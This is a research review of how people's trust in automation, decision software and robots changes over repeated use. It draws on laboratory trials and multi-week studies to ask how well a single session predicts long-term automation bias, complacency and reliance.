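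Most participants' trust varied at first and then became steadier. But the whole experiment took about an hour, which Guo and Yang acknowledge as a limitation. Trust that has settled by the hundredth trial could still shift over weeks, for instance if people change how they use the system.

### Errors that nobody notices

The running count works only if people see whether the machine succeeded. Guo and Yang assume they see this immediately, but at work they often don't. Suppose a clerk's software gets 5 per cent of its outputs wrong. The clerk checks one output in five at random, catches any error in it, and counts the unchecked outputs as correct. Only 1 per cent of outputs then look wrong, so the clerk's trust settles near 0.99 instead of 0.95.

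The mistake comes more from how the clerk counts unchecked outputs than from the number of checks. If the clerk left unchecked outputs out of the count, trust would still reach 0.95, but five times more slowly.

A hypothetical newcomer expects software to be right 95 per cent of the time, but the software they use is right only 70 per cent of the time and makes obvious errors. The table gives the model's predicted trust for the clerk, the newcomer and one of the clerk's colleagues, who sees every error. The predictions assume that successes and failures have equal weight and that errors occur at their average rate. The clerk and the colleague start at Beta(4, 2) and the newcomer at Beta(19, 1).

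| User | At the start | After 20 outputs | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague: software 95% right, every error seen | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Clerk: software 95% right, one output in five checked | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Newcomer: software 70% right, every error seen | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The clerk's trust passes 0.95 after about 43 outputs. An experiment that stopped after 20 outputs would show the clerk trusting the software slightly too little, although the clerk later trusts it too much.

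The opposite happens with the newcomer. Suppose they would get 80 per cent of cases right unaided, and know it. Their trust stays above their self-confidence for the first 30 outputs and falls below it after that. If they choose as Lee and Moray's operators did, they leave the task to the software at first and later do it themselves, so they stop adopting its errors. A one-hour study would therefore have overstated their long-run automation bias.

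As the clerk's trust grows, errors increase only if the clerk checks less. Someone who always checks one output in five passes on four-fifths of the wrong ones, however much their trust grows. Lee found some evidence that trust does reduce checking in a fourth experiment, where operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey describe how a decline in checking could reinforce itself. Their model, based on attention, covers both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately. A person busy with other tasks gives the automation a little less attention, and nothing goes wrong. Giving it even less attention then seems safe, so the person checks it less.

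Some invented figures show why the loop is hard to escape, again with software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time:

| Share of outputs checked | Average number of outputs between noticed errors | Share of wrong outputs passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Four in five | 25 | 20% |
| One in five | 100 | 80% |
| One in twenty | 400 | 95% |

Noticing an error should make a person check more again, but people notice fewer errors as they check less. Guo and Yang cite Manzey and colleagues for the view that failures change trust more than successes do, which would strengthen the effect of each noticed error. Laboratory tests of failure and recovery can measure how long the renewed caution lasts.

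Weighting failures heavily can offset the effect of careless checking on trust. If a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success, a clerk who checks two outputs in five ends up with a trust of about 0.95, which matches the system's actual reliability. The clerk still passes on 60 per cent of the errors, so a questionnaire showing well-calibrated trust does not prove that someone is checking well.

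The models thus predict that a first session can either overstate or understate automation bias. It should overstate the bias when people expect more than the system delivers and can see it fail. It should understate the bias when people start out sceptical of a system that is usually right, or when they check less over time and miss the errors that would have warned them.

Trust can depend more on whether people notice errors than on how good the system is. If the newcomer whose software is right 70 per cent of the time checked only one output in five and counted the rest as correct, 6 per cent of outputs would look wrong. Their trust would settle at 0.94, almost where it started, and nearly a third of what they relied on would be wrong.

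### The shape of the curve

Researchers who study practice often describe improvement with a power law, in which each further gain takes more repetitions than the last. For the share of wrong outputs that people follow, it can be written as

E(n) = E∞ + (E₁ − E∞) n⁻ᵇ

E(n) is the share of wrong outputs that people follow at the nth use, E₁ the share at the first use, E∞ the level at which the share settles, and b a positive number that sets the speed of change. If people follow 50 per cent of wrong outputs at first and eventually 10 per cent, and b is 0.5, they follow 30 per cent at the fourth use, 20 per cent at the sixteenth and 14 per cent at the hundredth. The formula also describes a rise if the final level is higher than the first. It could apply to an office worker with a decision aid or to a driver learning to use partial automation on the road.

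Most of the change comes early, but the early part of a curve is a poor guide to its final level. Suppose a second curve also starts at 50 per cent but settles at 20 per cent, with b at 0.79. Over the first four uses, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, which few studies could detect. By the hundredth use, they are at 14 and 21 per cent. A researcher who wants to know the long-run error rate has to measure it late or accept a wide range of possible values.

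The trust models imply different curves. In the Bayesian model, the distance between a person's trust and its final level eventually becomes inversely proportional to the number of uses, a power law with b equal to 1. In Lee and Moray's model with φ₁ at 0.5, the distance halves at every trial, so trust settles far sooner. Repeated measurements could distinguish between the models. None of these smooth curves can represent a sudden change, such as a person stopping all checks when given a second task.

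### People follow different paths

An average trust curve may not match any individual's. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three groups. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" followed the detector's record and then settled, the trust of "oscillators" swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout. One of the two measures used for the sorting was how badly the model predicted each person's ratings, so the model's good fit to the first group is expected. The groups show how far some people depart from the model, but they are weaker evidence that there are exactly three kinds of people.

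Other researchers have grouped people differently, and Chung and Yang (2024) summarise several of these groupings in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*. McMahon and colleagues used a robot whose recommendations were right 70 per cent of the time, and separated "followers" from "preservers", who trusted the robot less and complied less often. Liu and colleagues studied people taking over control of a vehicle and described a confident and a sceptical group. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly after a violation and recovered more of it.

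Chung and Yang repeated the drone task with 130 people and a less accurate detector, which was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time. They found the same three types. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without looking at the pictures. They also tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less of the technology beforehand. The researchers could predict a person's type from seven such characteristics with 70 per cent accuracy.

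If these types persist outside the laboratory, a first session would predict the later behaviour of disbelievers better than that of oscillators, who might look cautious or too trusting depending on the day. A sample with many disbelievers would also show less automation bias at every stage. If the more trusting participants dropped out of a long study, average bias could fall without any individual changing, and this could be mistaken for learning. Researchers therefore need to follow the same individuals as well as compare averages.

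The detector in this experiment shows another limit of models that reduce trust to one number. In the condition with 62 per cent reliability, 8 of its 44 "danger" alerts (18 per cent) and 54 of its 56 "clear" signals (96 per cent) were correct. A sensible participant would have doubted the alerts and mostly accepted the "clear" signals. At 70 per cent reliability, the alerts were right 67 per cent of the time and the "clear" signals 75 per cent, so the detector that was more reliable overall was wrong more often when it signalled "clear". A single trust score cannot capture this difference between alerts and "clear" signals, which affects how many commission and omission errors people make.

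Participants in Chung and Yang's experiment could see either the pictures or a second task on which they also earned points. Each switch between the two took half a second, so every check of the pictures took time away from the second task. Complacency occurs under this kind of competition for attention. But after every trial the screen showed whether the detector had been right, even to participants who had not checked. The experiment could therefore measure blind following, but it could not produce the clerk's kind of overtrust, which develops when errors are never discovered.

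## Repeated trials in the laboratory: errors, recovery and the first failure

Unlike Chung and Yang's participants, people who supervise a machine at work often get no report of its errors. Participants also got little sign of what they had missed in an experiment that produced some of the first laboratory evidence of complacency. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults work on three simulated flight tasks at once. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two levels steady. An automatic system handled the third task, watching four gauges for pointers that strayed from the middle.

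A pointer strayed 16 times in every ten minutes. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed. Failing to catch one was an omission error.

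For half of the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. The automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some of them, and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, reliability alternated between these two levels. Everyone worked for two hours in total, and the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. After that, people with changing automation caught more of the faults that the automation missed, and over 80 per cent of them from the fifth block on. Detection stayed low in the group with constant automation, although both groups had done well in training, when they watched the gauges without help. Once the automation stopped altogether, the constant group improved but never reached the other group's level.

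In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes. People who only had to watch the gauges caught faults very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. A ten-minute session, or one without competing tasks, would therefore have shown little complacency.

The constant group may have failed to improve because its members did not know when they had missed a fault. An unnoticed fault corrected itself after ten seconds, and the 1992 report mentions feedback only for correct responses. The group's members were like the clerk who counts unchecked outputs as correct. The researchers had predicted the result from the psychologist Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a fixed view of something on first meeting it, and the view hardens each time the thing turns up unchanged.

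Parasuraman and colleagues were somewhat surprised that participants whose automation missed seven faults per block did not differ significantly from those whose automation missed two. Each of these subgroups had only six people, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. If the result holds, automation that performs consistently can make people complacent even when it performs poorly.

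In another experiment in the same report, participants at first monitored the gauges more accurately when the computer took over the joystick task. This benefit faded over four rounds as they got better at doing everything by hand, which is why researchers need to keep measuring unaided performance.

### The first failure

People tend to handle a machine's first failure worse than its later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Before the first failure, they have never seen the machine go wrong, may have turned their attention to other work, and have had no practice at stepping in, all of which can change once they notice a failure.

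An average over many failures can hide how often people miss the first one. Suppose people miss the first failure 60 per cent of the time and every later one 20 per cent of the time. A laboratory that shows each participant ten failures will report an average miss rate of 24 per cent. A hospital whose software fails once every few years, with different staff on duty each time, will have a miss rate closer to 60 per cent.

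Each participant has only one first failure, so measuring the effect takes many people. If the true rate of missing it is 50 per cent, a sample of 40 will usually give an estimate between 35 and 65 per cent. In the gauge experiment, even the more reliable automation had missed 20 faults before the shutdown, so the shutdown was not a first failure. The researchers suggested that complacency could also limit performance when automation that is 99 to 100 per cent reliable breaks down, but they had tested nothing above 87.5 per cent.

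A one-session study that presents a faulty machine straight away measures the wariness or deference people bring with them, not the inattention that builds up while a machine works well. The volunteers in the smoke-filled building had seen the robot make only one trip. Dratsch's radiologists first had a short run of correct suggestions, which is closer to a test of that inattention. But the published rates average over all the wrong suggestions, so they cannot show whether the first did more damage than the last.

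In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in a laboratory with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. In each of three interactions, they chatted with the robot, chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings. The robot argued for a different survival item and criticised the ranking. It behaved faultlessly in the first two interactions, but in the third it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and interrupted. Its influence over the men's decisions then fell by more than half, and their reported trust dropped sharply.

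Half of the men met a Pepper robot that gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and the others met one that stayed motionless. Trust fell in both groups, but the fall affected people's decisions only in the group with the expressive robot. The researchers suggest that participants treated the expressive robot's mistakes more like a person's bad manners than like a technical fault.

These men reacted quickly, probably because nobody could overlook the failure, whereas people at the gauges could miss one completely. A reliable run therefore seems more dangerous when the error that follows is easy to miss. The Drexel figures may overstate the loss of trust, because an illogical argument is less persuasive whoever makes it. Everyone also encountered the errors in the third interaction, so fatigue or fading novelty could explain part of the drop. The experiment ended there, so it could not show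 whether the robot would have regained its influence.

### How far trust falls and how soon it returns

Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, tracked trust over a longer series of successes and failures. Their 21 participants, mostly students, played quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. A simulated monitor lit a warning lamp if it classified a glass as faulty, and participants then chose to pass or examine the glass. The screen showed the glass's true condition, and participants rated their trust. They did this 30 times with each of four monitors, which were right 100, 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, always starting with the perfect one.

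On a scale from 0 to 1, one failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three by 0.58. Five successes in a row raised it by only about 0.21. Guo and Yang's drone experiment also found that failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. Failures lowered trust less as participants became familiar with a monitor, as a Bayesian model that keeps a running count of successes and failures would predict.

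Trust in the perfect monitor reached the top of the scale after 13 trials. Participants knew that each block used a new monitor, and their trust in the next one started lower, at about 0.6. Trust in the imperfect monitors settled after 20 to 26 trials. It fell over time for the monitor that was right 70 per cent of the time, but not for the one that was right 80 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that the minimum accuracy a system needs to keep its users' trust is between these two levels.

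They also found that trust and behaviour moved together, though not consistently. Across the whole block, the correlation was 0.98 for the least accurate monitor, 0.67 for the next and 0.06 for the one that was right 90 per cent of the time. From about the nineteenth trial on, all three correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92. The researchers had averaged the scores over all participants and over ten trials at a time, which removes much of the noise, so these correlations are weak evidence of how well one person's rating predicts that person's next choice.

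Participants could not inspect the glass before deciding. Even the least reliable monitor was right 70 per cent of the time, so if good and faulty glasses were about equally common, the best policy was to follow it every time. Someone who sometimes rejected its advice would have followed fewer wrong signals but made more mistakes overall. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of how trust responds to visible outcomes, but little evidence of whether people learn to catch errors.

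During a single drive in a simulated automated car, drivers' trust rose while the car drove without trouble, dipped when a malfunction made it stop at the roadside, and recovered as it resumed normal driving. Drivers who had learned about such malfunctions and practised one beforehand showed no significant dip. These failures had mild consequences, and trust might return more slowly after a crash.

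In *Trust Development and Explainability*, Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024) divided 171 people into four groups, which used a learning assistant called PLANT for a week. PLANT gave two groups correct recommendations throughout. The other two received three correct recommendations, a faulty one on the fourth day, and three more correct ones. One group in each pair could read an explanation of how the system worked, which on the fourth day also covered the malfunction.

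| PLANT's recommendations | Mean trust, day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct, with explanation | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| Always correct, no explanation | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Faulty on day 4, with explanation | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Faulty on day 4, no explanation | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

Trust fell by 9 or 10 points after the error. A day later it had recovered fully in the group given an explanation and by less than half in the group without one. The five-point gap between the groups on day 5 is about as large as the margin of error on each average, so these figures do not establish that the explanation helped.

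People may be right to trust a system again after one error in seven. The danger is that they also go back to not checking it, which trust ratings don't measure. To find out how long caution lasts, researchers would need to introduce another error later and count how many people catch it.

### A bad start and a good start

Trust does not always return when a machine improves. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University describes an experiment in which automation went from 50 to 100 per cent reliable over 300 trials. Nobody told users how the automation was performing. Their trust kept falling to the end, even after the automation had stopped making errors. The lab attributes this to users learning early to ignore the recommendations and then having no reason to look at them again. They resembled the photocopier user in Gao and Lee's example.

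The lab has not yet tested this explanation, and boredom over 300 trials might also have lowered the ratings. But the contrast with the glass inspectors supports it, since they saw every outcome and their trust ended up in line with each monitor's accuracy. People whose first session is with a poor early version of a system may rely on it too little, and may keep doing so after the developers have fixed it.

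*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis from Eindhoven (2025), includes an experiment on early and late AI errors in repeated legal decisions, and another in which people planned deliveries over four sessions in two weeks. Across its studies, some initial experiences anchored people's behaviour, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a time. People became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with the AI, but according to the thesis this tolerance may not always be appropriate. Trust and reliance were related but developed differently.

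Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) varied the order of good and bad advice more systematically in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, an experiment with house-hunting software. They recruited people online for three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants had to find the one house out of 12 that met a client's requirements, for each of two clients in turn. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They could search by hand or ask the software for a suggestion, and check the suggested house's details before submitting it.

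In each session, the software was either entirely right or entirely wrong. The researchers assigned participants to the eight possible sequences of right and wrong sessions, and analysed the 201 people who completed all three sessions. Participants whose software started badly and then improved regained their trust, which rose after the second session and again after the third. Unlike the Dalhousie participants, they could check what the software told them.

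Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter. Their main evidence is that people who received good advice only in the first session reported more trust than people who received it only in the last. But this comparison averages trust over all three sessions. If trust carries over from one session to the next, good advice in the first session raises three of the ratings, while good advice in the last raises only one. The averages would then differ even if first impressions had no special effect.

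The records of what participants did are more useful for judging automation bias. From the published group sizes and percentages, one can work out how many of the wrong suggestions that people opened they went on to submit:

| Session with wrong advice | Earlier advice | Wrong suggestions opened | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 116 | 12 (10%) |
| Second | Wrong | 52 | 4 (8%) |
| Second | Right | 75 | 27 (36%) |
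| Third | Right in both sessions | 37 | 4 (11%) |
| Third | Wrong at least once | 77 | 8 (10%) |

After one session of good advice, people submitted 36 per cent of the wrong suggestions they opened, more than three times the rate among newcomers. Who chose to ask the software only partly explains the difference, because across all searches in the second session, including those by people who never opened a suggestion, the rates were 27 per cent after good advice and 4 per cent after bad. A one-session experiment with this software would have found few commission errors and missed the increase two days later.

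Two sessions of good advice did not have the same effect. Participants may have become better at the search by the third session, or its houses may have been easier to tell apart. Across all groups, people found the right house in 78 per cent of searches in the first session, 66 per cent in the second and 92 per cent in the third. The last group also had only 25 members. A reliable run can increase commission errors, but this experiment does not show how long the increase lasts.

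### A week without the machine

People who use a system only occasionally may forget some of what they have learned about it. Hunter, Konishi and colleagues tested this in *The Interaction Gap* with a simulated car that drove itself while the participant watched and could brake. Participants completed a tutorial and four short drives, then returned a week later for more drives. The analysis covers 25 participants.

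The more a person's trust had changed during the first visit, the more it tended to move back during the week (a correlation of −0.57). Of the 17 people whose trust had risen during the first visit, 12 came back less trusting, and of the seven whose trust had fallen, six came back more trusting. Hunter and colleagues suggest that people "forget" some of the trust or distrust they have gained.

However, random variation in questionnaire answers would produce much the same pattern. The score at the end of the first visit counts towards both changes, so if it happens to be too high, trust appears to have risen during the visit and fallen during the week. If nobody's trust had really changed, and the scores at the start of the visit, at its end and a week later differed only by random errors of equal size, the expected correlation would still be −0.5. About 16 of the 24 people whose scores had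 changed would then have moved back, compared with the 18 who did.

Some forgetting is still plausible. If it occurs, a person who uses a shared car once a month will stay closer to their initial level of trust than someone who drives one every day, so a first session would predict the occasional user's trust better than the daily user's.

### How far an hour of trials can stand in for months

Laboratory experiments look more representative of long-term use when exposure is counted in uses rather than hours. Trust in the glass monitors settled within about 25 trials, a number that a person who asks an assistant one question a day would take nearly a month to reach. The house-hunters had only six searches in a week and were still changing their minds at the end. If people learn from each outcome they see, a short experiment with many trials can show reasonably well how trust adjusts to frequent,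 visible errors.

Some experiments are too short even for this. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators completed four trials of about five minutes each. They handled four simulated flight tasks at once and could switch on automation for any of them. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two. The aviators used it about equally at both levels, and neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how long they left it on. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher.

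Ranes and colleagues see a gap between the aviators' beliefs and their behaviour. That may be right, but the aviators had only ten minutes with each level of reliability. At lower reliability, responses were slower and control was looser, which may be harder to notice than a wrong answer. With longer use, the aviators might have learned to tell the levels apart. If they would still have based their decisions on workload, a short trial with realistic demands would predict their later behaviour fairly well.

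Rare errors are harder to study in an hour. If each trial takes 20 seconds and a system errs once in 1,000 uses, a participant would have to work for five and a half hours, on average, to see one error. Researchers therefore use machines that fail far more often. The imperfect glass monitors were wrong at least 10 per cent of the time, PLANT was wrong once in seven recommendations, and the better of the two gauge systems missed one fault in eight. People who notice frequent errors have reason to stay alert, so these experiments probably understate how many errors people would overlook after months with a machine that almost never fails.

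In a more direct test, everyone would use the same automation, and it would first fail after 10, 100 or 1,000 uses, chosen at random for each person. A second failure a month later would show whether people were still wary, and a group doing the same work unaided would show how much of any change came from practice alone. Even this design would miss behavioural adaptation, because the work would stay the same.

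## Robots met again over weeks and months

People who have a robot around for weeks can change how they use it. Researchers have put robots in homes, a common room and a museum, and studied the same people several times. They usually asked how comfortable people felt, or how much they liked or trusted the robot. Only a few recorded what people left the robot to do.

In the summer of 2006, Koay and colleagues tested whether people's first preferences about a robot's approach would last. They worked in the Robot House, a home the University of Hertfordshire uses for experiments. Thirty-three staff and students took part in the first week, and 12 of them continued for eight sessions of about an hour over five weeks. Participants pressed a button when the approaching robot was close enough for them. The average distance for the 12 was 565 millimetres in the first week, 570 in the second and 514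 in the fifth. This change fell just short of statistical significance. If it was real, a researcher who stopped after two sessions would have missed it.

In the first week, the 33 participants let the robot come closer from the side than from straight ahead, and let a mechanical-looking robot come closer than a humanoid one. Both preferences faded among the 12 who continued, which Koay and colleagues attribute to habituation. But a difference that is clear among 33 people can lose statistical significance among 12 without getting smaller, and only three people completed the study with each of the four robot designs.

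Participants also seemed to want more control as they got used to the robot. In one task, they examined cups on a tray the robot had brought close to them. In the fifth week, five of the 12 found this the most comfortable task when they could stop the robot's approach, but only one did when they could not. People can feel more comfortable near a robot and still want the ability to overrule it, so the distance they keep is a poor measure of whether they would follow its advice.

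### Ratings that fell, rose or stayed the same

In the longest of these studies, *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 robots in users' homes for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. Users' evaluations of the robot fell at first and rose later. A study that ended before the rise would have suggested that people simply tire of such robots.

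De Graaf and colleagues say the rise is consistent with the mere-exposure effect, in which people like a new stimulus more as it becomes familiar. For example, a listener may start to like a dull song after hearing it on the radio every morning for a fortnight, despite learning nothing in its favour.

Mere exposure does not explain the earlier fall, because the robot was becoming more familiar then too. Something else must have outweighed the effect of familiarity, perhaps fading novelty or disappointment with what the robot could do. The rise also has other possible explanations, such as users finding better uses for the robot. Usefulness and enjoyment were among the things that mattered most to them once they had it.

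If mere exposure does make people like a robot more, it matters for automation bias because that liking might also lead them to trust the robot more without any evidence that it is reliable. The ratings from these homes cannot show whether that happened.

In *The persistence of first impressions* (2021), 49 people played a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart. Their view of the robot's competence stabilised fastest, while their sense of threat fluctuated most. Differences between more and less humanlike robots persisted, unlike the difference in approach distance at the Robot House.

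If people form a stable view of a robot's competence early, a first session is more informative. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to defer to it. But people's views can stop changing either because they have learned enough about the robot or because nothing has happened yet to change their minds, and three rounds of a game may be too few for them to see how a robot fails.

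Ratings can also improve because people get better at using the robot. In *User experience of human-robot long-term interactions* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2022), participants talked with a Pepper robot in ten sessions. Over time, they rated the interactions as higher in quality and Pepper as a better communicator, whether they talked about Covid-19 or general subjects. Some of this improvement may have come from participants learning how to speak so that Pepper understood them.

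For *Feeding the Coffee Habit*, Lim, Robb and colleagues (2023) installed a coffee-serving robot, the "Robo-Barista", in a university common room for six weeks. It took spoken orders, remembered customers' usual drinks and offered each person up to one free drink a day. One customer said that they now knew where to stand and how to talk to it. Among the 21 people who completed both the first and last surveys, the average score for negative attitudes to robots was 2.39 at the start and 2.40 at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

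That scale measures attitudes to robots in general, which six weeks with one coffee robot might not change. The researchers asked about trust in this robot only after people had started using it, and only eight users returned any of the questionnaires meant to track that trust. The study therefore cannot show whether trust in the robot rose or fell.

With customers' consent, the robot examined their faces for signs of tiredness and advised those who looked tired to add an extra shot of coffee. One customer wondered whether they always looked tired, and another suspected that the suggestions were random. The study could have tested reliance on a small scale by making some suggestions truly random and comparing how many people accepted those in the first and last weeks.

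### A robot that forgot what people taught it

*Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-session experiment in which people could see how often a robot was right. Sixty students each taught 25 household objects to a Fetch robot, which has a mobile base and one arm. They taught it five objects per session, and the first and last sessions were an average of 25 days apart.

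Participants put an object in front of the robot's camera, typed its name and saved as many pictures as they liked. To test the robot, they placed objects on the table and typed the name of one. The robot then pointed to the object it had matched to that name. Participants could test it on objects from any session so far.

The robot used one of three learning programs, each with 20 participants. The first program trained only on the current session's objects and so tended to lose the earlier ones, a fault that engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The second kept a separate record of each object to avoid this. The third stored all the old pictures and retrained on them every time. After each session, participants rated their trust in the robot on a scale from 1 to 5. With the forgetful program, the results were:

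| Session | Objects found correctly (approximate) | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.52 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.66 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 25% | 1.51 |

More than half of the fall in trust had occurred by the second session. A one-session study would have missed this fall because the robot's fault was forgetting earlier lessons, and in the first session there were none to forget. One-session studies cannot show how people respond to faults that appear only with repeated use.

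Trust held up better with the other two programs. The second stayed about 50 per cent accurate, and trust in it was significantly below its starting level only in the fourth session. The third program's accuracy fell from about 60 to 45 per cent, but trust in it did not fall significantly. Participants may not have noticed this smaller decline in accuracy, or groups of 20 may have been too small to detect a modest change in trust ratings.

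Trust in the second program began at 3.07, well above the forgetful program's 2.52, although both found about half of the objects in the first session. The two groups may have differed from the start, so the fall in trust within the forgetful program's group is better evidence that forgetting damaged trust than the final gap between the groups is.

Participants' choices of what to test may be better evidence of reliance than their ratings. In later sessions, many people with the forgetful robot tested it on more new objects than old ones. They may have learned that it did badly on old objects and avoided testing those, which would be an example of the specificity that Lee and See describe. Or they may have found the new objects more interesting. Because they tested fewer old objects, they saw the robot succeed more often than it would have on an even mixture, yet the group's trust still fell.

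These conditions made it easy to learn to distrust a robot. Participants knew which object was the cup, so they could see at once when the robot pointed to something else, and they lost nothing when it did. They were like the hypothetical newcomer who sees every error and adjusts. Someone who sends a robot to fetch tablets from another room has more at stake and may not notice if it brings the wrong packet.

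### What blind users left to a guide robot

Blind people often cannot check a guide robot's description of a scene by looking. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* followed six people, five blind and one with low vision, as they walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped robot. Each participant walked with it for about an hour, once a week for three weeks. The robot steered itself while the participant held its handle.

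When something blocked the way, the robot stopped and described the obstacle in a sentence generated by a language model. Participants could wait, speak to the people around them, or press a button to make the robot say "Excuse me, please move" or ask for help. The researchers staged some obstructions with actors, without telling participants, and ordinary visitors caused the rest.

The paper gives the number of alerts each person received, the share they acted on and the share of those actions that they left to the robot. From these figures, one can work out the underlying counts:

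| Participant | Left to the robot, week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| 2 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 25 of 27 |
| 3 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| 6 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 31 (52%) | 31 of 39 (79%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |

Delegation rose between the first and second weeks and then levelled off overall. Participants 2, 3 and 4 later behaved much as they had in the first session, but participants 5 and 6 eventually left far more to the robot. Most cells contain fewer than ten decisions, so a single choice can change a person's percentage a lot.

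Participant 6 explained that in the first week she was so used to asking people to move that she did not think of using the robot. Her behaviour in that first session reflected an old habit more than a judgement about the robot. Participant 5 said he had grown used to the robot and trusted it more. For participant 1, who valued doing things himself, the surroundings mattered more than familiarity with the robot. He used the robot's voice in the second week because the museum was noisy and people could not hear him, then mostly went back to using his own.

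Participants also relied on the robot when they waited for it to find a way through, but this reliance showed no such trend. They acted on 46 per cent of alerts in the first week, 39 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. Between the first and third weeks, three participants became more likely to step in and three less likely. These rates are rough because crowds varied from day to day and one crowd could set off several alerts. Participant 2 said she had learned that the robot was looking for a path when it shuffled back and forth, so she let it carry on.

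That knowledge saves effort when the robot can get through, but it could prolong the wait when the robot can't. In the third week, the robot sometimes got completely stuck at a slanted wall that its sensors detected too late. Participants then had to call for help and explain the problem before anyone moved the robot.

Several participants said the robot's voice carried better than their own in a noisy room, so pressing the button was often the sensible choice, and more delegation did not necessarily mean more automation bias. Each week participants agreed more strongly that the robot should do the asking, but their confidence in deciding how to act did not change reliably.

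However, the robot often wrongly described a queue as a crowd, and participants had to ask a bystander to find out that they should wait their turn. Anyone who accepted the description and had the robot tell a queue to move aside would have made a commission error. The researchers staged a queue every week, but the published delegation rates combine all kinds of obstruction, so they do not show whether commission errors became more or less common. A repeat of the study could count them separately.

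### A fire alarm after three weeks

In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues had six people each spend six sessions over three weeks with a Care-O-bot 4 robot in the Robot House, ending with an apparent emergency. The robot played music for them, helped with a shopping list and guided them through puzzles. It made serious errors on the first day for three participants and on the last day for the other three. For example, it revealed a participant's personal information to a visitor, and an experimenter pretended to find that it had left the gas on.

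At the end of the last session, an alarm sounded, a red light came on and the robot announced a fire in the garage. It asked participants whether they wanted to leave the fire to the robot, fight it with the robot, fight it alone or call the fire brigade. Of the three participants whose robot had made its errors that same day, two left the fire to the robot and one chose to fight it with the robot. None of the three whose robot had made its errors on the first day chose to involve the robot.

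Rossi and colleagues conclude that early errors damaged trust more than late ones, but acknowledge that few people took part. If three of the six participants would have involved the robot regardless of when it made errors, all three would end up in the late-error group by chance one time in 20.

The paper also reports an online storyboard study in which 154 people imagined living with a virtual robot and then faced a kitchen fire in the story. Their choices depended on the errors they had seen the robot make. But the clearest differences involved robots that made no errors and robots that made severe errors at both the beginning and the end, so the study does not show whether early errors matter more than later ones.

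An effect of timing would be hard to explain with the simpler trust models. In Guo and Yang's running count, the same successes and failures lead to the same trust in any order. In Lee and Moray's equation, recent faults weigh most, so errors on the last day should have hurt trust more than earlier ones. If the result from the Robot House holds, a long good record may protect a robot's reputation even when people have just seen it do something dangerous.

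Of these robot studies, this one came closest to testing whether people obey a wrong instruction from a robot they have known for a long time, but the robot offered a choice and did not tell anyone to do something mistaken. Everyone heard the alarm only at the end, so the study can't show what the same people would have chosen on their first day. *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024) names the effect of robots' errors on long-term trust and reliance as a subject for future research.

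The house-hunting experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues did count how often people accepted wrong suggestions in later sessions, but it used software rather than a robot and put only two days between sessions. Researchers could run a comparable test by placing a guide robot in an office for a month, then staging an evacuation like the one Robinette and colleagues used. People new to the robot and people with no robot would need to face the same alarm for comparison.

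### Why liking and use are poor substitutes for reliance

Without such a test, falling enthusiasm for a robot is not enough to show that automation bias is falling, since even liking and trust can change separately. With the forgetful Fetch robot, ratings of trust and competence fell sharply, while ratings of warmth and discomfort showed no significant change.

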